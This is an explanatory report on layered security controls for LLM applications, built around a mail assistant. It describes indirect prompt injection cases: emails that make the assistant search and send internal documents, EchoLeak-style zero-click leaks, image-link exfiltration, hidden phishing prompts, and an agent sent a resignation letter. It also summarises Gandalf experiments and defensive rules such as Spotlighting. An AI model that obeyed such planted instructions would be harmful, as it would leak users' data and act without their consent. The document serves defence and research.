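# Defence in depth for LLM applications: preventive, detective, responsive and corrective controls by risk class

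## What an LLM application is, how it is attacked, and the four functions of a control

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Security engineers call each safeguard a control. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international standard better known as ISO/IEC 27002, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". It also notes that a control may not always have its intended effect, which is the main reason to use more than one.

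A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM application connects the model to prompts, documents, memory, tools and ordinary code, which together turn that text into actions. Output that would only be foolish in a chatbot can do damage in an application that can open files, query a database and send mail, so the application's controls have to cover much more than the model.

### One request, from inbox to outbox

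One example of an LLM application is a company's mail assistant that can read a user's mail, search the company's internal documents and send mail from the user's account. The user asks it to summarise the mail that came in overnight and to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates.

In the first steps, ordinary code, with no model involved, fetches the unread messages from the mail server and then looks for internal documents relevant to the request. Applications usually do this with a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The code converts the request into numbers in the same way and retrieves the nearest passages. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

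The code then assembles the prompt from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the emails, the retrieved passages, a description of the available tools and whatever the assistant has saved in memory from earlier sessions. The model receives this as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its output one token at a time.

Some of that output is prose for the user. Some of it may be a tool call, which is a short structured string that names a function (here, the one that sends mail) and specifies the recipient, subject, body and attachments. The model cannot send anything itself, so the application's code reads the string, passes the instruction to the mail server and appends the result to the prompt. Then the model runs again. These steps can repeat many times for one request. At the end, a message goes out from the user's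 address with the user's permissions, and the supplier cannot tell how it was produced.

Code can inspect a proposed call before it is executed and refuse it. Such a check is an action gate. The general architecture in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), guidance from the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also has filters on the model's input and output, which ANSSI describes as defence in depth against malicious requests and unwanted behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts monitoring components and human operators as parts of the system. That seems right for the mail assistant, because if a person has to approve each message to an outsider, an attacker has to get past that person's attention too.

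### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", the two main attacks, loosely. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish between them. A jailbreak induces a model to violate its safety policies, for instance to give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection makes a model or application treat an attacker's text as instructions. They add that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, but that prompt injection also covers stealing data, misusing tools and extracting the hidden prompt.

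In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in something the model reads, such as a web page, document or email, and needs no access to the application. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually working against the company that runs it, while the victim of an indirect injection is typically a user who has done nothing unusual.

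The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. The threats they listed included personal assistants that read emails containing instructions, access personal data and send emails as instructed. They added that an assistant that both reads and sends email could pass the hostile text on to the next inbox, as a computer worm does. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also warns in *Generative AI Models* (2024) that an injected instruction, given sufficient privileges, can cause an email containing the chat history to be sent from the victim's own inbox.

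### Why the model cannot simply ignore the attacker

A newcomer's natural reaction is that the application should label the email as data and have the model obey only the instructions. The difficulty lies in how the model receives its input. At each step it computes a probability for the next token from all the tokens so far,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

and the sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ holds the company's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email, one after another. The formula has no separate place for commands.

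Web developers met an older relative of this problem in SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved it. They hand the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison misleads people, because current models have no such separation to enforce and may never get a complete fix of that kind. (He concludes that designers should concentrate on limiting what a successful injection can do.)

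A chat template wraps each part of a prompt in special tokens that label it as belonging to the system, the user or a tool. Each model family has its own markers, so the same role can correspond to entirely different token sequences, as the templates listed in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) show. But the markers are also tokens, and training gives them an influence over the output that is weaker than a rule enforced by code.

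*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internal states of models from four architectures to see which role a passage registers as. The passage's style determined the role, and the role tags gave no reliable boundary at any layer. An email written like a user's request can therefore register as one, whatever labels surround it. The model won't necessarily obey every such email, and training can make obedience rarer, but labelling alone can't secure the application.

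### The example attack

An outsider emails an employee. The message looks like a routine supplier query, but part of it instructs the assistant to find certain internal documents and send them to an outside address. When the employee asks for the morning summary, code puts the email into the prompt. The model proposes a document search and then a message with attachments, and the tools carry out both. The attack is awkward to stop because the assistant performs each of these operations legitimately on other days.

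Closely related attacks have worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. In June 2025 a flaw in Copilot, which its discoverers called EchoLeak, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the same research team later found three more such flaws. An attacker's email could make Copilot retrieve and leak confidential material even if the victim never opened the message, clicked a link or approved an action, and Microsoft's protections against injection failed to prevent it. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and the researchers knew of no affected customers. None of the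 three required Copilot to send an email, so a designer who guards only the mail tool, the obvious way for data to leave an application, may miss other routes.

Those attacks were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals have started using the technique too, on a scale that is unclear. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). One invoice email contained a hidden block meant to make the summary include a false request to change a vendor's payment details. This attack can work even if the assistant can only write summaries, because an employee who believes the summary may change the details.

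### Four functions

A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens. In the example attack, an action gate could block any message that sends an internal document to an address outside the company, unless the user confirms the recipient. The gate is a deterministic control, meaning ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input, no matter how persuasive the email was.

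A detective control identifies an event or an attempt but does not stop it by itself. For example, the company might log every search and tool call, and raise an alert when the application reads external mail and then, in the same session, immediately looks up documents unrelated to the user's request.

A responsive control contains an event in progress. When the alert fires, code suspends the session, revokes the assistant's credentials for mail and document search, and holds any message still in the outgoing queue. A corrective control then repairs the damage and removes the cause. Staff delete the hostile email from every mailbox and from the assistant's memory, replace any passwords in the leaked documents, and fix the rule that let the message through.

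Responsive and corrective controls are easy to confuse because both act after detection, but the first contains the attack and the second repairs its cause and the damage. If the company has only the responsive control, the session stops and no further documents leave. An hour later, an administrator finds nothing wrong with the account and restores it. The email is still in the inbox, so the attack runs again at the next summary. If the company has only the corrective control, staff clean up thoroughly on Monday, but the leak has continued since Friday. Containment can be automatic and quick because it doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. Repair does require that, and it can't undo all the damage, since changing a leaked password makes the old one useless but an outsider who has read a price list still knows the prices.

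A control's function depends on how it operates, so the same device can have two functions. A guard model is a separate model that classifies text or proposed actions as acceptable or not. It is preventive when it blocks an email and detective when it only records a warning.

### Where the division comes from, and how catalogues cut it

Defence in depth began as a military idea: holding a series of positions instead of a single line at the frontier. Nuclear engineers adopted it before computer security engineers did. The usual illustration is now the Swiss cheese model from accident research, which *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) applies to LLM applications. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

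The functions come from accounting and audit. A second signature on a cheque prevents a wrong payment, a monthly reconciliation with the bank detects one, and an adjusting entry corrects the books. Security adopted the three terms, and the current ISO/IEC standard still uses them. Each of its 93 controls has one or more of the tags preventive, detective and corrective, according to ISO27001security, a site devoted to these standards. There is no responsive tag, so suspending the mail assistant's session and repairing its rules would both count as corrective. A second set of tags (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) does allow containment to be classified separately from repair.

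Those five words are also the original functions of the Cybersecurity Framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, sorts them by subject into families such as access control and incident response. The definitions in NIST's glossary describe a control by its effect on risk or the means it consists of, and don't specify when it acts.

Like ISO/IEC, Amazon's cloud division puts containment and repair in one category, but it calls that category responsive rather than corrective. Its guide *Implementing security controls on AWS* (AWS, 2026) divides controls into preventative, proactive, detective and responsive, and its examples of responsive controls include quarantining a virus and patching a system. Its proactive controls, which other schemes would usually call preventive, keep people from creating resources that break the rules. FedVTE,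 a US government training programme, teaches that corrective controls "respond to and fix" an incident, and adds deterrent and recovery controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use preventive, detective, corrective and compensating controls. A compensating control normally means a substitute for one that an organisation cannot use.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), on the security of open agentic systems, instead sorts controls by seven locations: prompt, planner, tool, runtime, supply chain, audit and governance. It places kill switches under runtime and revocation under governance, although both would help contain the example attack.

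None of these schemes is wrong, but the same label can cover different controls in each. A supplier who reports "responsive controls in place" under the AWS scheme may have a patching routine but no means of suspending a session, or the reverse.

### Trust level and risk class

The trust level of a component or piece of data sets how far it may influence what the application does. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses two levels, in which the prompt written by the system's designer is trusted and data from outside, including web pages, retrieved documents and tool results, is not. Real applications need more levels. ANSSI recommends that organisations map all external modules and data sources and assess their confidence in each. In the mail assistant, the order from most to least trusted would be the company's instructions, the user's request, an internal page that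 any employee can edit, and a stranger's email.

A risk class applies to a whole application. It reflects the harm the application could do and determines how strong its controls should be. According to ANSSI, the measures depend in part on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is to the organisation's business. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give an example of why the application matters: a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

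An application's risk class and the trustworthiness of the text it reads can vary independently. A tool that summarises public web pages reads text of the lowest trust, but it belongs in a low risk class because it has no access to private data and no power to act. A payroll assistant belongs in a high class even if it reads only the company's own verified records. Giving the mail assistant the power to send raises its class but doesn't change how trustworthy a stranger's email is. A common mistake is to confuse the two and trust everything inside an application because the application is important and internal.

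### Four views and three disputes

Practitioners disagree about where the protective effort should go. Some would stack filters in and around the model until little gets through. Others would separate components by trust level and set limits outside the model. A third group assumes that some attacks will succeed and invests in detecting, containing and undoing them, and a fourth would settle the application's risk class first and let that determine the rest. Much of the disagreement comes from differing answers to three questions of fact. The first is whether layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls layering the field's oldest principle and, for generative systems, its least examined. The usual calculation in favour of layering multiplies the layers' miss rates together, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. The second question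 is whether the layers hold against an attacker who knows them and designs the attack to get past them. The third is whether detection and response act before the documents are gone, without so many false alarms that people stop looking.

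## The case for stacking filters in and around the model

Advocates of stacking filters accept that every filter misses some attacks. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and says that its defences do not depend on blocking every attempt. On this view, a designer needs several filters that miss different attacks, because an attack then has to get past all of them.

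A team can add a classifier or a few lines of system prompt to an existing application without rebuilding it. The mail assistant can still read a stranger's email, search the company's documents and send a reply, whereas a design that forbids some combinations of these actions removes some of what the user wanted. Filters can also make attacks harder. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) argues that layers push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify or need more resources. A criminal who used to send one working email to ten thousand companies may give up if each email has to be tailored.

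### What the example email has to get past

Before the hostile email exists, the model's developer trains the model to rank instructions by source. The company's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's request, then emails, web pages and tool results. The developer generates conversations in which a lower-ranked passage conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. The model should still treat the lowest-ranked text as information, so a good summary of the supplier's email mentions the question about delivery dates but ignores the instruction to search for documents.

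Anthropic trains its browser agent this way, putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound authoritative or urgent. Google DeepMind (2025) uses an automated red team (a program that attacks a system on its owner's behalf) to probe the Gemini models constantly for weaknesses. Such training is a preventive but probabilistic control. It makes the document search less likely, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models infer a passage's role from its style, and a model that does this will sometimes rank a well-written email too high.

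The next safeguard marks the untrusted text so that the model has a better chance of distinguishing it from the rest of the prompt. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, dates from a March 2024 research paper and has three modes. In delimiting, code places a random marker before and after the email, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between the markers. The marker is random because an attacker who could guess it could fake the end of the email and then write as if they were the user. Datamarking inserts a special character between all the words of the email, so there is no single boundary to fake. In encoding, code converts the whole email into base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits, and the system prompt tells the model to decode and summarise the email without following any instructions in it. Microsoft notes that the modes differ in ease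 of use, protection and how much they interfere with the model's task. It has since built the technique into Prompt Shields, its commercial injection filter.

Google similarly surrounds the content with reminders telling the model to stick to the user's task and ignore any others. AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* recommends prompt templates with fixed slots for user text, perhaps wrapped in XML tags, and likens them to the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection. That comparison overstates the protection, for the reason David C gave. Marking is a preventive control that takes little effort, but it still relies on the model to comply.

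Before the email enters the prompt, code can also pass it to an input classifier, a separate model trained on examples of injections. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The application also needs a rule for handling what the classifier flags. Google's Gemini blocks the response if all the material looks malicious, leaves out the offending items if only some does, and otherwise proceeds. The mail assistant could drop the supplier's email, summarise the rest and tell the user why one is missing. Anthropic's classifiers also check for manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and change how the model behaves when they flag something.

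Prompt Shields also sends alerts to Microsoft's security console, where staff can connect them with other alerts, so it is both a detective and a preventive control. An input classifier can still miss the example email, which was written to look like routine business. Its polite request for "the relevant specifications" contains none of the usual phrases about ignoring previous instructions.

Suppose the email gets through and the model proposes a message with internal documents attached. A guard model on the output then compares the proposal with the user's request. It can flag the message without detecting the trick, because a question about delivery dates doesn't call for sending confidential files to an unfamiliar address. Google uses a check of this sort, called self-reflection, in Workspace Studio. It tracks the prompt, context and output together to detect drift from the task. But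 a guard model that reads the email along with the output is also a language model, so the attacker can include a paragraph addressed to it.

The last checks concern what leaves the application. A model's answer can leak data without any tool call if it contains an image link with the stolen text in its web address, because the user's browser loads the image automatically and sends that address to the attacker's server. Google's code does not display images from external addresses, and Google says the EchoLeak method of leaking data therefore does not apply to Gemini. Google also removes links that its Safe Browsing service considers suspicious and leaves a note saying so. Microsoft blocked the image route after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported it, and then blocked some untrusted links as well. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve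 and send it.

Some of these exit checks are deterministic. Microsoft says it prefers deterministic defences where available because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It uses probabilistic filters because nobody has yet found a deterministic way to detect an injection. Microsoft's approach partly supports this view, since it stacks filters but does not expect them to be enough.

### The multiplication argument

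Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of hostile emails and the guard model on the output also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. Of a thousand hostile emails, a hundred pass the classifier and ten of those pass the guard. A third filter of the same quality would leave one. Building three filters that each catch 90% looks far easier than building one that catches 99.9%, and this explains most of the enthusiasm for stacking.

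The calculation rests on independence. Write $A$ for the event that the classifier misses an email and $B$ for the event that the guard misses it. What is always true is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the guard's miss rate on the emails that the classifier has already missed. Independence means that this rate is the same 10% as on hostile emails in general. But the hundred survivors aren't a random sample. They may be the best-written emails of the thousand, and if the guard misses half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%. If the same emails fool both filters, it is 10%, and the second filter has contributed nothing. It can also fall below 1%, if the guard happens to be especially good at what the classifier overlooks, and a sensible designer would choose the second filter with that in mind.

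Filters also stop legitimate mail. If an application blocks a message whenever any filter flags it, it blocks every legitimate message that at least one filter wrongly flags. Tests of stacking therefore have to measure security and usefulness together, which most early tests did not do.

### Gandalf the Red

The largest experiment on this question used Gandalf, a website run by the security company Lakera where players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. More than a million people have played since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment using the game, which ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The researchers list Lakera as their affiliation.

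It is often hard in this research to decide whether an attack succeeded. The game avoids this problem because a player has to enter the password to advance, so it labels each success automatically. Players also see every refusal and adapt by trying something else.

There were six levels. On the first, the model knew the password and had no instruction to protect it. The second added a short instruction to keep it secret. Three intermediate levels, which players met in random order, each had one stronger defence:

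- a substring check, in ordinary code, which blocked replies containing the password and, in the general version, messages containing words such as "password" or "secret";
- a checker, which was a second call to the same language model, asking whether the exchange gave the password away;
- a long system prompt, with detailed rules and examples of tricks.

The last level combined all three. The researchers also assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and to one of three tasks: an open-ended chatbot, a tool that only summarises text, and a chatbot that only discusses wizards.

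Security, in their scheme, is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a success. Usefulness is the share of ordinary users' sessions that the defence never blocks. A developer who gives usefulness the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, wants the defence with the highest value of

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda\,R,$$

where $Q$ is security and $R$ is usefulness. A defence that blocks everything has perfect security and a usefulness of zero. To estimate usefulness, the researchers submitted 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 awkward ones that they had written to trigger the defences by mistake, such as a request for good ways to protect a password.

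#### What combining defences gained

Few players beat the level that combined all three defences. Of those who reached it, having beaten each defence separately, 2.9% won in the open-ended task, 6.3% in the summarising task and 6.4% in the wizard task. The combination looks weaker when success is counted by session, with attackers succeeding in 0% to 42% of sessions depending on the model and task. In several of those cases, attackers succeeded in a smaller share of sessions against the long prompt alone than against the combination. That comparison is biased against the combination, because only the most skilled players got far enough to attack it.

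The number of prompts that winners needed supports the claim about the attacker's effort. Against GPT-4 in the open-ended task, successful players used an average of 1.4 prompts on the undefended level and 4.7 against the short instruction. The averages were about 14 to 34 for the three single defences and 87 for the combination. Few players beat the combination, so its average is rough.

To compare the defences on identical attacks, Pfister and colleagues took the final prompt from each intermediate session in two of the tasks, discarded the ones that the short instruction already stopped, and replayed the rest against all three defences. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three. Each defence blocked some attacks that the other two missed, so the combination was more secure than any one alone.

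Blocking a message if any of the three defences flagged it gave a security score of 0.87 and a usefulness score, measured on the awkward prompts, of 0.62. Blocking only if all three flagged it lowered security to 0.15 and raised usefulness to 0.99. Three yes-or-no outputs can be combined under 256 possible rules, few enough to try them all. For a developer who weights security and usefulness equally, the best rule scored 0.79, against 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring all three. For a developer who gives usefulness three-quarters of the weight, the best rule scored 0.85, and blocking on any flag scored 0.68, the lowest of the three. So letting any single filter block a message, the obvious way to stack filters, is often not the best.

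The low usefulness figure of 0.62 comes from prompts that the researchers designed to cause trouble. On ordinary prompts, the combined defence wrongly blocked about 2% with GPT-4 or GPT-4o-mini, and 11% with the older GPT-3.5. The crudest filter, the substring check, caused most of the wrongful blocks. With GPT-4, it alone wrongly blocked 26.3% of the troublesome prompts, the same share as the full combination, while the checker and the long prompt each wrongly blocked 3.5%. Someone building the mail assistant could reasonably drop a filter like that and keep the other two.

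Defences can also change the replies to ordinary questions, which counts of blocked messages don't measure. Under the long system prompt, GPT-4's replies to such questions shrank to a median of about 85% of their undefended length, and their content changed too. Shorter replies aren't always worse, but this result qualifies the claim that filters leave an application's abilities intact, at least for defences inside the prompt.

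The checker was weaker than the researchers expected. They suggest that a second copy of the same model tends to be vulnerable to the same attacks as the first, so the two do not fail independently. They also warn against ranking the three defences by these results, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the checker.

Another defence cuts an attacker off after a set number of flagged messages in a session. The researchers tested it only on recorded data, by replaying the prompts from winning sessions through the defences. A limit of three would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed every individual filter, because the players who sent them had usually had earlier messages flagged. In the terms used for the mail assistant, this is a responsive control built on the detective ones. It would help less against an outsider who can write from a new address each time.

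#### What narrowing the task gained

The narrower applications were harder for players to attack. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels in the open-ended task, 1.12 in the wizard task and 1.01 in the summarising task, and the order was the same for the other two models. Even at the second level, where the defence was simplest, 38% of attackers' sessions against GPT-4o-mini failed in the open-ended task, compared with 81% in the summarising task.

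A narrow task makes deviations easier to notice. In a summarising tool, any reply that isn't a summary is suspect, whereas an open-ended chatbot might legitimately produce almost anything. This is a reason to give the mail assistant separate functions for summarising and for answering suppliers, rather than build one general helper. Pfister and colleagues add that a developer should check that users can accept the restriction.

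The experiment is limited evidence about the mail assistant. It tested only one kind of harm, password leaks, and involved no tools. The attackers typed directly into the application, although the summarising task imitates an indirect injection by treating their text as a document. The models date from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers replayed prompts on GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, the long system prompt caused no false refusals among the awkward prompts, so the loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve.

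### What developers have measured since

Browser agents are harder to defend because they read arbitrary web pages and can click, type and send on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the defences of one such agent, in the Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. In one case, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

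OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. The stack also includes monitoring, safety instructions in the prompt, and a request for confirmation before the agent sends an email or completes a purchase. Fortune (2025) also lists a mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials and another that keeps the user watching while it operates on sensitive sites. OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It published no success rates with this account, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

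Google has described a suitable test but not its results. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and then off. Between tests, staff collect new attacks in a catalogue, generate variants and retrain the classifiers on them. While the slower retraining goes on, they can block a new attack quickly, if crudely, by changing the configuration of a central set of rules. This corrective work is one of the better arguments for having several kinds of filter.

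When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, according to Anthropic's published figures.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
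| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 5% for the original safeguards. Either version would appear as a layer in a product diagram, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's list of layers without figures like these. Anthropic itself says that an attack success rate of about 1% still carries meaningful risk.

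The rate also depends heavily on where the model works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported figures for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In that setting, the outer layers prevented little more than a quarter of the successes, much less than the multiplication argument would suggest.

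Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the figures don't form a single trend. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Still, the improvement is large, and it weakens the old assumption that the model is always the most vulnerable part of the system.

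### Filters on an assistant that has work to do

An assistant with memory and tools can be attacked in more places than a chatbot. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) accepts that input and output filters cover a model that takes one input and returns one output, but argues that they don't cover an agent. A document retrieved today can alter the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Using a seven-layer model of such systems, Chu argues formally that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For the mail assistant, this means that a second and third classifier on the inbox do nothing about a hostile note already in its memory, which is a reason to spread filters across layers rather than judge the defence by how many it has.

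A more awkward objection concerns usefulness. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and tested eight defences on tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads along the way. None of the eight combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Text filters were fast but gave no robust protection against sophisticated attacks, while some controls on the agent's actions tripled the cost or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. The paper tested the defences one at a time, so its results don't count against combining them, and a supporter of stacking would say they show why combining them is necessary.

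But they also found that many defences had scored well on older tests by suppressing the surrounding content, which those tests never required the agent to use. An assistant handling real email does have to use it. For example, a supplier may write that the order form has changed and ask the customer to return the new one to the logistics department, and the user may tell the assistant to deal with it. The assistant then has to follow an instruction from a stranger's email because the user wants it to. If the system prompt forbids obeying anything between the markers, the assistant can't do what the user asked. If the filters let such requests through, they have to distinguish this supplier from the attacker by the content of two very similar emails.

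## The case for separating components by trust level and setting limits outside the model

Advocates of separation assume that a model that reads a stranger's text may end up doing what the stranger wants, so they treat the model as untrusted and focus on what the surrounding code lets it do. They prefer this to relying on a filter to tell an honest supplier's email from an attacker's. If the mail assistant cannot send a confidential document to an unknown address, it matters much less whether it follows an attacker's instructions.

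### A deputy that anyone can confuse

In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The mail assistant fits this description because it can open the company's documents and the attacker can't, so the attacker only has to trick it into opening them. Krakauer and Schaad (2026) point out in *Where Does MCP Security End?* that the original confused deputy problem had a deterministic fix, limiting the authority attached to each request, and that nobody has an equivalent fix for an LLM.

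David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" in his December 2025 NCSC post. He tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. They should then focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain the system's actions, rather than only on keeping hostile text away from the model. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

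He also repeats a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. While reading a stranger's email, the mail assistant would have a stranger's rights, so in most companies it could not search documents or send email. The security consultancy NCC Group similarly criticises the common design in which one model can call any function at any time, and recommends limiting the model's capabilities according to the data it is processing. Taken literally, the privilege rule stops the assistant from using internal documents to answer a supplier, which is half of what the user asked for. Most of the designs below try to restore that ability by dividing the work.

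The French and German cybersecurity agencies reached a similar position by way of zero trust, an approach to network security in which no user or component gets access merely because it is already inside the network. ANSSI and the BSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in August 2025. The Universidad de los Andes, which catalogues AI policy documents, lists its six principles:

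- authentication and authorisation;
- restrictions on input and output;
- sandboxing;
- monitoring, reporting and controlling;
- threat intelligence;
- awareness.

In its summary, ANSSI stresses limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. The principles don't prescribe a particular technology, so a company still has to work out where the boundaries lie in its own application.

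### Four zones for the mail assistant

The mail assistant divides naturally into four zones. The untrusted zone contains emails, attachments, web pages and any internal page that many people can edit. The model zone contains the language model and its prompt. The policy and identity zone is ordinary code that checks who the user is, what that user may do and which rules apply, and it includes the action gate. The execution zone contains the tools and the credentials they use. The table shows one reasonable way to control what passes between the zones.

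| Crossing | What may pass, and in what form | Check |
|---|---|---|
| From policy and identity to the model | The standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the tools this task needs, but no passwords or keys | The user has logged in, and the tools match the task |
| From untrusted content to the model | Text with a label recording its origin | For company documents, the user's own right to read them |
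| From the model to policy and identity | A proposed call with fixed fields for recipient, subject, body and attachments | Code rejects malformed calls, and the action gate applies the rules to the rest |
| From policy and identity to execution | The approved call, with a permission valid for that call only | The tools accept calls only from the gate |
| From execution to the outside world | An email or a web request | The destination is on a list of permitted ones |
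| From execution back to the model | The tool's result, labelled with the origin of its contents | The same treatment as any other text of that origin |

The design deliberately gives email text no way to change the rules and the model no direct connection to the tools. Filters can still operate on the second crossing, but no later step relies on them.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that authorises the actions of company agents. It also uses four zones, but draws the boundaries differently. Its planner zone contains both the model and its retrieval component, and trusts neither. The mail assistant instead keeps content apart from the model, because each piece of data needs its label before the model mixes it with other data. *VeriWeave Govern* also splits policy and identity into a context zone, which supplies facts such as the user's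 role and the classification of the data, and a governance zone, which contains the deterministic code that decides. The fourth zone, execution, covers the tools and the systems for human approval. Separating facts from decisions highlights a weakness, because even flawless decision code will approve a leak if someone has marked a confidential price list as public.

Security engineers also speak of a trusted computing base, meaning the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. In this usage "trusted" means that security depends on the component, whether or not it deserves confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the attack surfaces of AI agents, include four things:

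- the model's weights and the system prompt;
- the code that runs and confines the tools;
- the storage and issuing of credentials;
- the index of the company's own documents, with the process that builds it.

User input, outside content and tool output are outside the base. The base includes the weights, even though the same survey describes the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything executes it. Someone who tampers with the weights could plant behaviour that ordinary testing misses, so the company has to protect them, but it also has to check what the intact model writes. The index is easy to forget, but in the mail assistant it contains pages that any employee can edit, so anyone with an internal account can add text that the model may read.

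### Limits that any application can have

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. A mail assistant needs to read mail to summarise the inbox, but it doesn't need to delete messages or create forwarding rules. An attacker who got it to create a forwarding rule would receive every later email. When the user asks for a reply, code can grant permission to send one message and revoke it afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends limiting permissions in this way with tokens that carry a reduced version of the original authority.

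The model should also have no access to credentials. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos describes an arrangement in which the model names a tool, and a separate process fetches the password from a vault, makes the call and returns a cleaned-up result. If the model can still write the request's web address, however, a hijacked model could send the request, including the password, to the attacker's server. In a stricter version, which the article calls a sealed tool, the model chooses only the tool and its parameters.

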